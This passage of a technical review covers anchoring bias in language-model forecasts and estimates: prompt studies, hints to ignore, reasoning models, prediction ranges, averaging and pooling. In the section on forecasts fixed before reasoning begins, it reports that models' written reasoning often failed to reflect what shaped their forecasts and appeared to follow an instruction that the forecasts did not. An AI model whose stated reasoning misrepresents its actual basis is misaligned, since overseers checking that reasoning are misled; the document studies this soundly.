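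Considering the opposite thus seems to offset the anchor's pull without removing it, and it can overcorrect. Students who argued against the high anchor gave estimates 0.26 standard deviations below the average, while those who argued against the low anchor gave estimates 0.12 above it, reversing the anchors' usual effect. The groups had only 10 or 11 students each, so the figures are rough. Mussweiler and colleagues also warn that someone who suspects an influence that does not exist can spoil an accurate estimate by correcting for it.

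### Starting from a base rate

A second method for human forecasters is to start from a better number. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner recommend beginning with the base rate and only then turning to the details of the case.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating whether a government will fall within a year, and 12 of 60 comparable governments did. The forecaster starts at the base rate of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. A news report that is twice as likely to appear if the government will fall as if it won't doubles the odds to 1 to 2, or a probability of 0.33. A forecaster who began with the news report might have started much higher and never considered how rarely governments fall.

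The base rate in this method is itself an informative anchor. A forecaster can adjust too little from it or take it from the wrong group of past cases.

### The test of 38 prompts

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers tested instructions to use base rates, along with many other prompts. Four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after their training data ended. The control prompt was just a request for a probability, and each of the other 37 prompts added or changed one thing. The table shows some results from the study's main analysis, where a negative change means better forecasts.

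| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Average distance from 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 13.4 |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in "yes" | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 | 17.2 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Imagine that the event happened, then that it did not | −0.008 | 15.4 |
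| Do not let initial values influence the forecast | +0.001 | 11.9 |
| Start from a prior and update it with each piece of information (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose five answers and select the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. The gains from base rates and frequencies were significant in a simpler analysis that treated about 390 forecasts per prompt as independent. They are not independent, because four models answered the same questions and probably made many of the same mistakes. In the main analysis, which allowed for this, the p-values were 0.25 for base rates and 0.13 for frequencies after a correction for testing 37 prompts. (The study lists 0.77 for both, apparently because it applied the correction twice.)

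The gains are also small, roughly 5 or 6 percent of the models' average Brier score, and they may not come from better use of history. Both prompts lowered the average forecast from about 45 to 43 percent. If only 35 percent of the events happened, for example, lowering every forecast by as much as the average fell would alone improve the score by about 0.005. The two harmful prompts raised the average forecast to 47 or 48 percent.

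The change of +0.001 with the anchoring warning shows only that the warning did not improve ordinary forecasts, because the questions contained no planted anchors. Forecasts made with the warning were closer to 50 percent than those made with any other prompt. A general warning does not identify which number to distrust or whether that number biases the estimate up or down, so a model may become more cautious about everything. The warning also conflicts with the base-rate prompt, which tells the model to start from an initial value.

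The harm from the Bayesian prompt is more surprising because that prompt also starts from historical data. The researchers suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. The models may, for example, have counted the same evidence repeatedly. A model that starts at 0.20 and doubles the odds three times for a single fact reaches 0.67, when doubling them once would give 0.33. Repeated counting would be consistent with these forecasts being farther from 50 percent than those from any other prompt, but the study did not examine the updates.

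One of the prompts had the model list reasons for and against, and another had it imagine both outcomes. Both loosely resemble considering the opposite, a method used with people, but neither called for arguments against a particular number. Their gains were small and not significant.

A second study used the same 100 questions to test 18 longer prompts, including combinations of those that had looked most promising, and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Combining all the promising prompts from human research lowered the Brier score by 0.009, and base rates with frequencies lowered it by 0.004. Base rates and step-by-step reasoning had each lowered it by 0.011 alone, but combining them brought no improvement. None of these results was significant. The gains may have shrunk because choosing the best of 37 prompts tends to favor ones that scored well by chance.

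The only significant change in score was again for the worse, by 0.023. It came from a prompt written by experienced human forecasters that asked for odds, then for related statements that would change those odds if true, and then for a final forecast. A procedure that suits skilled people can therefore make a model's forecasts worse. All six models are now well out of date, and they had no way to search for base rates.

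### Ignoring a hint, and giving hints on both sides

Lou and Sun deliberately added anchors to questions from a game in which people predict prices, temperatures and other everyday quantities. Each prompt included a relevant fact, such as the temperature at the same time last Sunday, and in 12 questions it also included a high or low prediction attributed to another player. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times.

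The researchers then tried several remedies. One told the model that the hint contained an expert's answer, which it should ignore. Others asked it to reason step by step, to state general principles first, or to reflect on its reasoning and correct it. The table shows the gap between the average answers given after each of the two predictions, as a share of the gap between the predictions themselves. Each figure is the median across the 12 questions, calculated from the published differences.

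| Remedy | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Ignore the expert's answer | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Reason step by step | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| State principles first | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.94 | 0.86 |

None of the remedies made much difference. Without them, it may be reasonable to follow another player's prediction, since that player could know something. That reason no longer applies when a model is told to ignore the prediction, because a model that obeyed would give the same answer whichever prediction it had seen. On one question, each model's average answers still differed by exactly as much as the predictions did.

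Lou and Sun's result agrees with the SynAnchors tests, in which asking models to think carefully also failed. It is worse than the result of the grading experiment, where a warning at least stopped GPT-4.1's grade on one summary from following the earlier score. Lou and Sun used old models and only 12 questions, but telling a model to ignore a number is clearly not a reliable way to remove the number's effect.

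Giving GPT-4 both predictions at once appeared to work better. On one question, its average answer was 3,078 without a prediction, 2,695 after the low one, 3,738 after the high one, and 3,078 again after both. On all eight questions where the original answer lay between the two predictions, giving both brought the average back to that answer, at least approximately.

The anchors can cancel in this way even if the model is as sensitive to them as before. Suppose each anchor gets the same weight, w, and the prior estimate gets the rest:

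estimate = prior estimate + 2w × (midpoint of the anchors − prior estimate)

If the midpoint equals the prior estimate, the last term is zero for any w. For example, if the prior estimate of a river's length is 150 kilometres and each anchor has a weight of 0.3, anchors of 100 and 200 kilometres leave the estimate at 150. Anchors of 200 and 400 raise it to 240.

The other four questions support this. On one, GPT-4 answered 234,700 without a prediction, and both predictions were higher than that. Its answers averaged about 381,500 after one prediction and 522,600 after the other. When it saw both, its answer was about 453,500, almost exactly halfway between those averages. Someone trying to balance the anchors deliberately would have to know roughly what the model would say without them, and could then leave them out. Including both is more useful when the numbers are real evidence from different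 sources, since a model that sees only one source has no other to offset its influence.

Lou and Sun also compared these answers with the model's original answer, not with what actually happened, so an answer that returns to the original is not necessarily more accurate.

### Longer reasoning in negotiations

Studies disagree on whether reasoning models resist anchors better than other models do.

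Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had pairs of models bargain over 161 items from Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements. Each condition had 322 negotiations. In one condition the seller had instructions to open with a price above its target. In another, the buyer also knew about this tactic. The researchers scored each agreed price from the buyer's side:

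buyer's score = (highest acceptable price − agreed price) / (highest acceptable price − buyer's target price)

They set the highest acceptable price 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. A drop of 0.40 in the score therefore means that the price rose by 28 percent of the gap between the two targets. These are the drops compared with negotiations in which the seller had no such instructions:

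| Buyer | Seller opens high | Seller opens high and buyer knows the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. QwQ was less affected by the high opening offer than Qwen2.5, the model it was built on, whether or not it was told about the tactic. But o1 did better than GPT-4o only when it was told about the tactic. Otherwise, its score dropped slightly more than GPT-4o's.

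Knowing the tactic reduced the effect for the ordinary models too, but did not eliminate it. This warning was more specific than the ones in the forecasting and hint experiments. The buyer learned from it that the opening price was a bargaining move and was too high, and so knew to correct downward.

However, a higher agreed price is not clear evidence of anchoring. A seller who opens high has more room to make concessions, and a buyer who meets the seller halfway will pay more even if the opening price doesn't change what the buyer thinks the item is worth. The reasoning models were also tougher negotiators in general. Even without the tactic, o1's average score was 0.21, compared with −0.04 for GPT-4o. In one negotiation over an apartment, both buyers knew the tactic, and the seller opened at $2,850 with each. GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept pushing toward its target of $1,530 and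 settled at $1,950. o1's lower price may reflect persistence more than a better estimate of the rent.

### Longer reasoning in management decisions

Kraishan found no such benefit in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, which used 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families answered them in 12,350 calls. The anchoring score measured how far the average answer moved toward the anchor, as a share of the answer scale. It averaged 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-option scale.

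Across all six biases, reasoning models showed slightly more bias than similar models that did not reason. The difference was 0.031 (95 percent interval −0.010 to 0.074), so it could easily be due to chance. Bias also did not reliably decline when models reasoned for longer.

That comparison covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens where the models allowed it, and recorded how many tokens they used. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens at the lowest positive limit and 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all three positive limits, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the smallest one. The results are therefore weak evidence about models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens or look for evidence while reasoning.

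Only five of the scenarios tested anchoring, so even with thousands of calls, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of reasoning for this bias. Anchoring was strongest in the ordinary, non-reasoning version of Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.20) and weakest in the reasoning version of Qwen3 (0.11). With so few scenarios, this difference is only weak evidence that reasoning helps.

Kraishan also tested an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015. With five scenarios, this narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), and two of the seven models did not improve. Even if the effect is real, it removes only about a tenth of the anchoring. It is also unclear why restating an anchor should weaken it. In the SynAnchors study, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often when its answer did not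 shift than when it did.

Takenami and colleagues used many more items than Kraishan, but their measure mixes anchoring with bargaining skill. Kraishan isolated the anchor better but had too few scenarios to rule out a useful effect. The tasks also differed in what the models could reason about. A model acting as a buyer could return to the target price in its prompt, just as the larger Qwen3 models could recall the lengths of two rivers and compare them. A model acting as a manager, deciding what share of a budget to allocate, had no such figure. Reasoning may help mainly when it leads the model to a number that does not depend on the anchor.

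If so, results from one task are a poor guide to another. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that biases reduced in one context often return when the context changes. For forecasts, the benefit would depend on whether the model has a base rate, a calculation or recent evidence to work from.

### Forecasts fixed before the reasoning begins

Longer reasoning can do little about an anchor if the model's answer is in effect fixed before it starts to write. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for such early answers in Eternis-Forecaster, a family of reasoning models trained for forecasting. The questions were open-ended, with short answers such as the name of an organisation, and the prompts included news articles.

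Sarfati and colleagues used forced answering, which makes the model answer without reasoning first. The forced answers and their confidence largely matched those the model gave after full reasoning, which improved accuracy only slightly. They could also use the spread of the forced answers to decide which questions needed reasoning. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47 percent without any loss of accuracy.

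Matching early and final answers show that reasoning seldom changed the outcome, so any number in the prompt that influenced the early answer would usually have kept its influence. The reasoning may still have served a purpose, because a model might reach an answer quickly and then confirm it with a sound argument.

The written reasoning was also an unreliable record of what had shaped the forecast. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article that had strongly influenced the forecast, the reasoning failed to reflect the change in 23 percent of cases. When they added fabricated articles, it failed to reflect their influence in only 2.9 percent of cases. Someone who checks a model's reasoning for signs of anchoring may therefore miss some of it.

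Other evidence for early decisions is less direct, because it concerns the choice to use a tool, which is simpler than estimating a probability. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on the internal values of reasoning models to predict whether they would use a tool. The classifier was sometimes right with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. Changing those internal values reversed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

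Classifiers of this kind can also give misleading results. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found that a classifier did no better than chance at identifying the final answer 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but was right 86 percent of the time one token before. The classifier had detected a word the model was about to write rather than an earlier decision. Forced answering avoids this problem because it compares answers the model actually gives.

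Instructions to disregard information have a similar problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models on events from before the end of their training data and told them to forecast as if they did not know what had happened. Their forecasts still differed from those of models that did not know the outcomes. The difference was largest in reasoning models, even though their written reasoning appeared to follow the instruction most closely. If an anchor does not appear in a model's written reasoning, that is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it.

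None of these experiments combined forced answers with planted anchors. A researcher could show a model a high or low anchor, record its forecast before any reasoning, and then let it reason in full. If the anchoring index stayed the same, that would mean reasoning had not reduced the anchor's effect. A lower index after reasoning would support Takenami and colleagues' conclusion on a task that involves no bargaining.

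## Ranges, repeated estimates and pooling as remedies

With the remedies discussed so far, the model still gives one number. Other remedies have it give a range or a whole distribution, several estimates to average, or separate judgments of the evidence that a formula then combines.

### Asking people for a distribution

Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, give two reasons why asking for a distribution might weaken an anchor. Describing a distribution takes more mental effort, which may leave less for starting at the anchor and adjusting from it. A distribution also resembles the anchor less than a single number does, and anchoring tends to be weaker when the anchor and the requested answer are dissimilar. Strack and Mussweiler's students, for example, were less affected when they compared a building's height with an anchor and then estimated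 its width. A third possible reason is that describing a distribution requires thinking about values on both sides of the anchor, which is a mild form of considering the opposite.

Asking for a range may do little to reduce anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people build a range outward from their best guess. If an anchor has already moved the guess, the range will move with it. A language model also writes the numbers in a range one after another, so the first can act as an anchor for the rest.

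Holm and colleagues tested the idea in a preregistered online experiment with 732 participants in the United States. Participants estimated prices for a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on one Saturday night in February 2023. Four groups first said whether the average price was higher or lower than an anchor of either $134 or $546, the lowest and highest actual prices. Two of these groups then typed their estimate of the average. The other two drew a histogram of the prices, using 16 bands from $0 to $799, and the researchers calculated an average from each histogram. A fifth group drew the histogram without seeing an anchor.

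| Form of answer | Average after $134 | Average after $546 | Gap | Anchoring index (from medians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | $292 | $481 | $189 | 0.53 |
| Histogram | $339 | $418 | $80 | 0.16 |

The gap was 58 percent smaller with histograms, far more than chance would explain, but some of the reduction may come from the drawing tool. The middle of its scale was $400, so anyone who spread the bars too widely would pull the average toward $400. Both groups' averages did move that way, one up from $292 and the other down from $481. The pattern was similar in the group without an anchor, which averaged $363 with histograms and apparently $341 when the same people then typed an estimate. Holm and colleagues found that leaving out the top and bottom bands hardly changed the results, but people may still have spread the bars too widely across the other 14.

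The true average was $279.50. Drawing a histogram reduced the average participant's error by $32 after the low anchor and by $37 after the high one. But the low-anchor group's average became less accurate, going from about $12 too high with single estimates to $60 too high with histograms. Individual answers varied less, but more of the remaining error was in the same direction.

The anchors also narrowed the histograms. The average standard deviation was $151 without an anchor, $141 after the low anchor and $134 after the high one. People who had seen an anchor therefore described prices as less varied, although nobody had told them anything about hotels in Rome.

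The benefit did not fully carry over to the next question. When participants who had drawn a histogram then typed in an average, the two anchor groups' averages differed by about $145. Anyone using this method should therefore calculate the average from the distribution rather than ask for it separately.

The histograms described how prices vary between rooms, whereas forecasters usually want a range that shows how unsure a person is about the average. The experiment is therefore encouraging but indirect evidence that asking models for ranges helps.

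### Scoring a range

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value. If a model gives 90 percent prediction intervals for 1,000 quantities, about 900 should contain the true value. Coverage alone is easy to game, because a model could give absurdly wide ranges for nine questions in ten and ranges that can't contain the true value for the rest.

The interval score, which Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, also takes account of width:

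interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value

The distance is zero if the range contains the true value, and α is the probability the range leaves out, so α is 0.10 for a 90 percent interval. Lower scores are better. If a river is 200 kilometres long, a range of 120 to 180 kilometres scores 60 + 20 × 20 = 460, while a range of 100 to 220 kilometres scores 120.

The score is proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Raising the upper limit by one kilometre always adds 1 to the width, but it also reduces the penalty by 20 whenever the true value lies above the range. The added width equals the expected reduction in penalty when the probability of a value above the range is 1/20, so the best upper limit is the forecaster's 95th percentile. The same reasoning makes the 5th percentile the best lower limit.

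The continuous ranked probability score is a common way to score a complete distribution. It adds up the Brier score's squared error for the question "Is the value below x?" over every possible x. If a forecaster puts all the probability on one number, the score equals the absolute error.

### How well models' ranges hold up

In three sets of tests, models' ranges were usually too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, which uses rough estimation problems from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. One problem is to estimate how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Answers are given as exponents of ten, so 13 stands for 10 trillion. On 500 test questions, the 99 percent intervals from three small commercial models contained the answer only about 65 percent of the time.

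Asking for more confidence did not help much. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Stated confidence | Coverage of the ranges it wrote | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, Epstein and colleagues collected the model's most probable whole-number answers until their total probability reached the target. This improved coverage, but at the 90 percent level it widened the ranges so much that the interval score worsened from 27.9 to 33.3. At 99 percent, the score improved from 238 to 191. A score of 238 is very poor. The penalty at that level is 200 for each power of ten by which a range misses, so the score implies that the misses averaged about three powers of ten, although a few enormous misses may account for much of that average.

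Epstein and colleagues also corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction:

1. Collect the model's ranges for questions with known answers.
2. Measure how far each answer lies outside its range, with a negative number if it lies inside.
3. Sort these distances and find the one that is large enough for the desired share of the questions. With 500 questions and a 90 percent target, it is the 451st smallest.
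4. Extend both ends of every new range by that distance.

For example, if the margin is two powers of ten, a range from 10⁵ to 10⁷ becomes 10³ to 10⁹. The corrected ranges reached almost exactly the intended coverage. Averaged over the three models, the interval score for 99 percent intervals fell by 59 percent. The method guarantees coverage only on average across questions, and only when new questions come from the same source as the old ones.

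In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for full distributions instead. They calculated 178 statistics from data on American health, salaries and company funding, using random combinations of conditions so that few of the answers would appear in training text. One example is the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models chose a type of distribution and its parameters, and Renda and colleagues compared these distributions with estimates from a few randomly drawn records.

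They conclude that a model's distribution is worth about five such records, but this varied by subject. The central estimate of o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the truth than a five-record estimate on 74 percent of the health questions, 51 percent of the funding questions and 37 percent of the salary questions. Its continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better, was 1.17 times that of the five-record estimate on health, 1.01 times on funding and 2.42 times on salaries.

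Coverage also varied by subject. If normal distributions are calibrated, about 80 percent of true values should lie within 1.3 standard deviations of their means. On the funding questions, even the best models were overconfident, and a range of about three standard deviations was necessary to cover 80 percent of true values. But on salaries, the models were underconfident.

Renda and colleagues also compared ways of asking, including one prompt for the parameters of the distribution and another for five percentiles. None made an important difference to accuracy or calibration. The prompts themselves could have introduced anchors. To explain the units, the parameter prompt mentions a typical company that has raised about 3.5 million dollars, and some of the questions ask about this kind of funding. The percentile prompt includes worked examples with house prices and temperatures. Every model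 saw such numbers, so the comparison cannot show whether they affected the estimates.

The largest of these tests is about the future. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, took 1,000 numerical questions from news articles, with answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. Eleven models could search about 320,000 earlier articles before giving a 90 percent interval. None came within ten percentage points of the target:

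| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, chance shifts coverage by only two or three percentage points either way. Coverage was above 80 percent for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65 percent when it was over 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko used an interval score on a logarithmic scale so that questions with large answers would not dominate the average. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4 on this measure, despite slightly lower coverage.

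Wording mattered more here than in the OpenEstimate tests. Coverage fell from 75.3 to 68.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6 to 67.0 percent for Opus 4.6 when the prompt didn't state a confidence level. In a version with background information but no search, more reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65 to 73 percent. It made no consistent difference to GPT-5.1, whose coverage was 77, 78 and 76 percent at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

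Some of the questions test recall more than forecasting. One asks how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide annually by 2035, a figure they settled in November 2024. A model that knows such a figure can give a very narrow range and be right, so coverage on uncertain questions may be lower than overall coverage.

### Why better calibration is not less anchoring

None of these three studies planted anchors, so none shows whether ranges reduce anchoring. A model can be well calibrated and strongly anchored, or the reverse. Suppose a river is 180 kilometres long and two models each give a 90 percent interval after an anchor of 100 or 300 kilometres:

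| | Range after 100 km | Range after 300 km | Anchoring index of the midpoints | Contains 180 km? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60–220 km | 140–300 km | 0.4 | Both times |
| Model B | 145–155 km | 145–155 km | 0 | Neither time |

Model A has better coverage and a much better interval score (160 against 510), but only Model B's ranges are unaffected by the anchor. The conformal correction would not remove the anchor's effect on Model A, because it adds the same margin to both ends of the range and leaves the midpoint where the anchor pulled it. The correction could even hide the problem, since a wide range looks cautious wherever its centre is.

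Testing a range for anchoring requires high and low anchors and a separate index for the lower limit, the middle and the upper limit. An anchor might move only one end, or pull both ends inward without moving the middle. The narrower histograms in the hotel experiment suggest that the width is also worth measuring.

### Five weighted estimates in one call

Jhang tested whether asking for several estimates at once reduces anchoring in models. One prompt asked for a single answer, and another asked for five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it was to be right. Software then calculated the weighted mean. In an example from another part of the study, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a keen birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its single answer was 2 percent. Its five estimates were 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with weights of 0.15, 0.30,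 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, for a mean of 1.925 percent.

The anchoring test had 50 questions and used the random and supposedly reliable numbers described earlier, all wrong by a factor of 1.5. The table gives the average index on Jhang's logarithmic scale.

| Model | Random number, one answer | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, one answer | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
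| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |

Only three of these results come from confirmatory tests, which Jhang committed to in advance. Two tested whether single answers from Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b shifted toward random numbers, and neither found a significant effect (p = 0.32 and 0.44). The third tested whether five estimates changed Sonnet's index for random numbers. The change of −0.06 (95 percent interval −0.19 to 0.05) was not significant either, though Sonnet had almost no anchoring to remove.

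The other results in the table are descriptive. The value for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.95 to 0.34, and the value for gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20, but zero is well inside the intervals for both changes (−1.99 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and −0.79 to 1.10 for gpt-oss-120b). These results therefore don't establish that the method helps one model and harms the other.

The two changes may mostly reflect noise in the single answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the interval for the index ran from −0.92 to 0.97 with one answer and from 0.03 to 0.42 with five estimates. The first interval is so wide that some pairs of single answers must have differed by very large factors for reasons unrelated to the anchors. The higher index may therefore reflect a modest pull that random variation had hidden.

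The figures for supposedly reliable numbers are more consistent. The index was higher with five estimates than with one in all six configurations, and the interval for the increase excluded zero in three of them. The opposite happened in the hotel experiment. One reason may be that a model can include the anchor among its five estimates. For example, a model that would give 150 as its only estimate might list an anchor of 225 with a weight of 0.2, which would raise its mean to 165. The source was always wrong in this test, although following a reliable source more closely is often sensible.

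Asking for several estimates also reduced accuracy elsewhere in the study. In one test, the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, so the right answer was 100 percent. The average answer from gpt-oss-120b was 7 points too low when it gave one estimate and 18 points too low when it gave five. This was the only one of 45 confirmatory tests in which the effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang considered important. Estimates cannot go above 100 percent, so any spread among the five pulls their mean down. The same problem affects very likely and very unlikely events in general.

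Jhang later separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Four models answered probability problems with exact solutions. Asking for several estimates instead of one raised the average error from 5.1 to 7.8 percentage points, and asking for weights as well raised it to 10.5. Replacing the weighted average with a simple average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points. Asking the models to work through the arithmetic instead reduced the error to 0.8 points.

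### Changing the response scale

People and models favour certain numbers on a scale from 0 to 100, and a number in the prompt may be easier to copy when the answer uses the same scale. Jhang therefore tried unusual scales, such as 0 to 13, and converted the answers back to percentages. In a pilot with irrelevant anchors, this reduced the gap between GPT-4o-mini's answers after high and low anchors from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, but the pilot had only four problems in each condition.

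A larger, preregistered experiment with four models found that the unusual scales mainly made answers less accurate. The experiment had no planted anchors, but its problems contained percentages that a model could copy. The models repeated one of these numbers in 31 percent of responses on the scale from 0 to 100, and in fewer than 2 percent on scales that ended at 13 or 15. However, the average error increased by about 6.8 percentage points on both of the shorter scales.

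The drop in copying on smaller scales was also no longer detectable when Jhang converted the answers to percentages before checking for matches. A model that answers on a scale of 0 to 13 cannot write "90", but it can write 11.7, which is 90% of 13.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Another approach is to collect separate answers and average them. Averaging reduces the errors that differ between answers, but it leaves the errors they share:

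root-mean-square error = √(shared bias² + independent standard deviation² / number of answers)

Suppose a prompt pulls every estimate 10 units too high, and each estimate also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10.

| Number of answers averaged | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 |

Averaging five answers removes most of the error that averaging can remove, and no number of answers can bring the error below 10. If an anchor in the prompt moves each answer 40 percent of the way toward itself, the average will move just as far. Averages of larger samples will agree more closely with one another, which may make the result look more trustworthy than it is.

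The median of repeated estimates can be more accurate than the mean when a model copies the anchor in only a minority of its runs, but it does not remove the bias when every run shifts by a similar amount.

Estimates that a model writes in one response are even less independent than estimates from separate runs, because the model generates each one from text that includes the earlier ones. Human studies that Jhang cites found that averaging a person's repeated guesses can improve accuracy, but those guesses were separated in time. The closest equivalent for a model is asking the question again in new conversations, preferably without the anchor. Removing the anchor from the prompt eliminates the bias it causes across all the estimates, which more repetition cannot do.

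Repeated runs can also correct the width of a range. Averaging the limits of several ranges leaves them about as narrow as before. Epstein and colleagues propose taking a low percentile of the lower limits and a high percentile of the upper ones, such as the 5th and the 95th for a 90 percent interval. They prove that this would recover the right range if, in each run, a model draws on only a random slice of its full distribution and treats it as the whole. This assumption would also explain why coverage hardly rises when they ask for a higher confidence level. But a model that simply tends to give ranges of a certain width would show the same pattern and gain less from the method. An anchor that shifts every run in the same direction would also shift the combined range.

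### Crowds of models

Using different models helps if they make different mistakes. For estimates with equally large errors, the benefit depends on the correlation, r, between those errors:

equivalent number of independent estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent estimates, 12 are equivalent to 1.8, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only two. The earlier example has the same correlation if the shared error varies across questions with a standard deviation of 10, because half of each estimate's squared error is then shared.

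Pooling would not fix an error that every model in the pool makes, and evidence from 2026 suggests that models share several estimation errors. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, the average answers of all seven models moved toward the anchors. In the grading experiment, seven of eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included a low earlier score. A pool of those models would still have been anchored, though less than its worst member. The 11 models in QuantSightBench all gave ranges that were too narrow, and most did worst on very large quantities.

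Models that share a tendency can still make different errors on the same questions, though. Two models can both be overconfident while one guesses too high and the other too low, and averaging their estimates would then cancel some of the error. The OpenEstimate results are more worrying, because every model family tended to overestimate, and errors in the same direction do not cancel.

The evidence for pooling models comes from forecasts without planted anchors. In 2024, for example, a pool of 12 models rivalled a human crowd on 31 such forecasts. Jhang cites *Diversity is the strength of the AI crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the gain from combining forecasts can depend on how diverse and how correlated they are. A market price can therefore add more than another model, because traders may have different information and make different errors.

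To test whether pooling several models' answers reduces anchoring, a researcher would have to give each model the same questions with high and low anchors, calculate each model's shift on every question, and compare the anchoring index of the pooled answer with that of a single model. With a simple mean, the pooled shift is the average of the individual shifts. The pool can therefore improve on its average member only by reducing random error, unless it gives less weight to the models that follow anchors most or uses a median that leaves them out.

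### Judging each piece of evidence separately

The methods above combine complete answers. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, combine judgments of evidence instead. In most forecasting systems, a model reads everything the search has found and then writes a forecast, so a striking number in one article can affect how it reads all the others. In LEAP, the model never gives the final forecast:

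1. A search collects the evidence, and the set then stays fixed.
2. The system calculates a starting estimate from past data, such as a history of prices. If there are none, a model supplies one without seeing the evidence.
3. In a separate call for each item, the model sees the question and that item only. For a numerical question, it reports what value the item points to and how strong the evidence is. For a choice between options, it reports how far the item supports each one.
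4. The system groups items that come from the same source and keeps one from each group.
5. A fixed formula, based on Bayes' rule, combines the starting estimate with the remaining judgments.

For numerical questions, the formula is a weighted average like the one for an anchor and a prior estimate. In an invented example, past data suggest a price of 100, one article suggests 130 and another suggests 110, all with a standard deviation of 20. The three get equal weight, so the forecast is 113.3. Without the first article it would be 105, so that article raised the forecast by 8.3. LEAP reports this difference for every item, which shows users how much any one number contributed much more reliably than a model's written reasoning does.

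Grouping matters when several articles repeat one report. If three articles gave the figure of 130 and the system counted each one, the forecast would rise to 120, but with grouping it stays at 113.3. Grouping addresses the problem Lu and Zhang found when they added several articles supporting the same answer. But the model names the source of each item without seeing the others, so it may not notice that two differently worded articles rely on the same report.

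For numerical questions with past data, LEAP also discards any item that points to a value more than four standard deviations from the starting estimate. In the example, the limits would be 20 and 180. This rule removes absurd numbers but not plausible anchors, such as a mistaken figure of 130.

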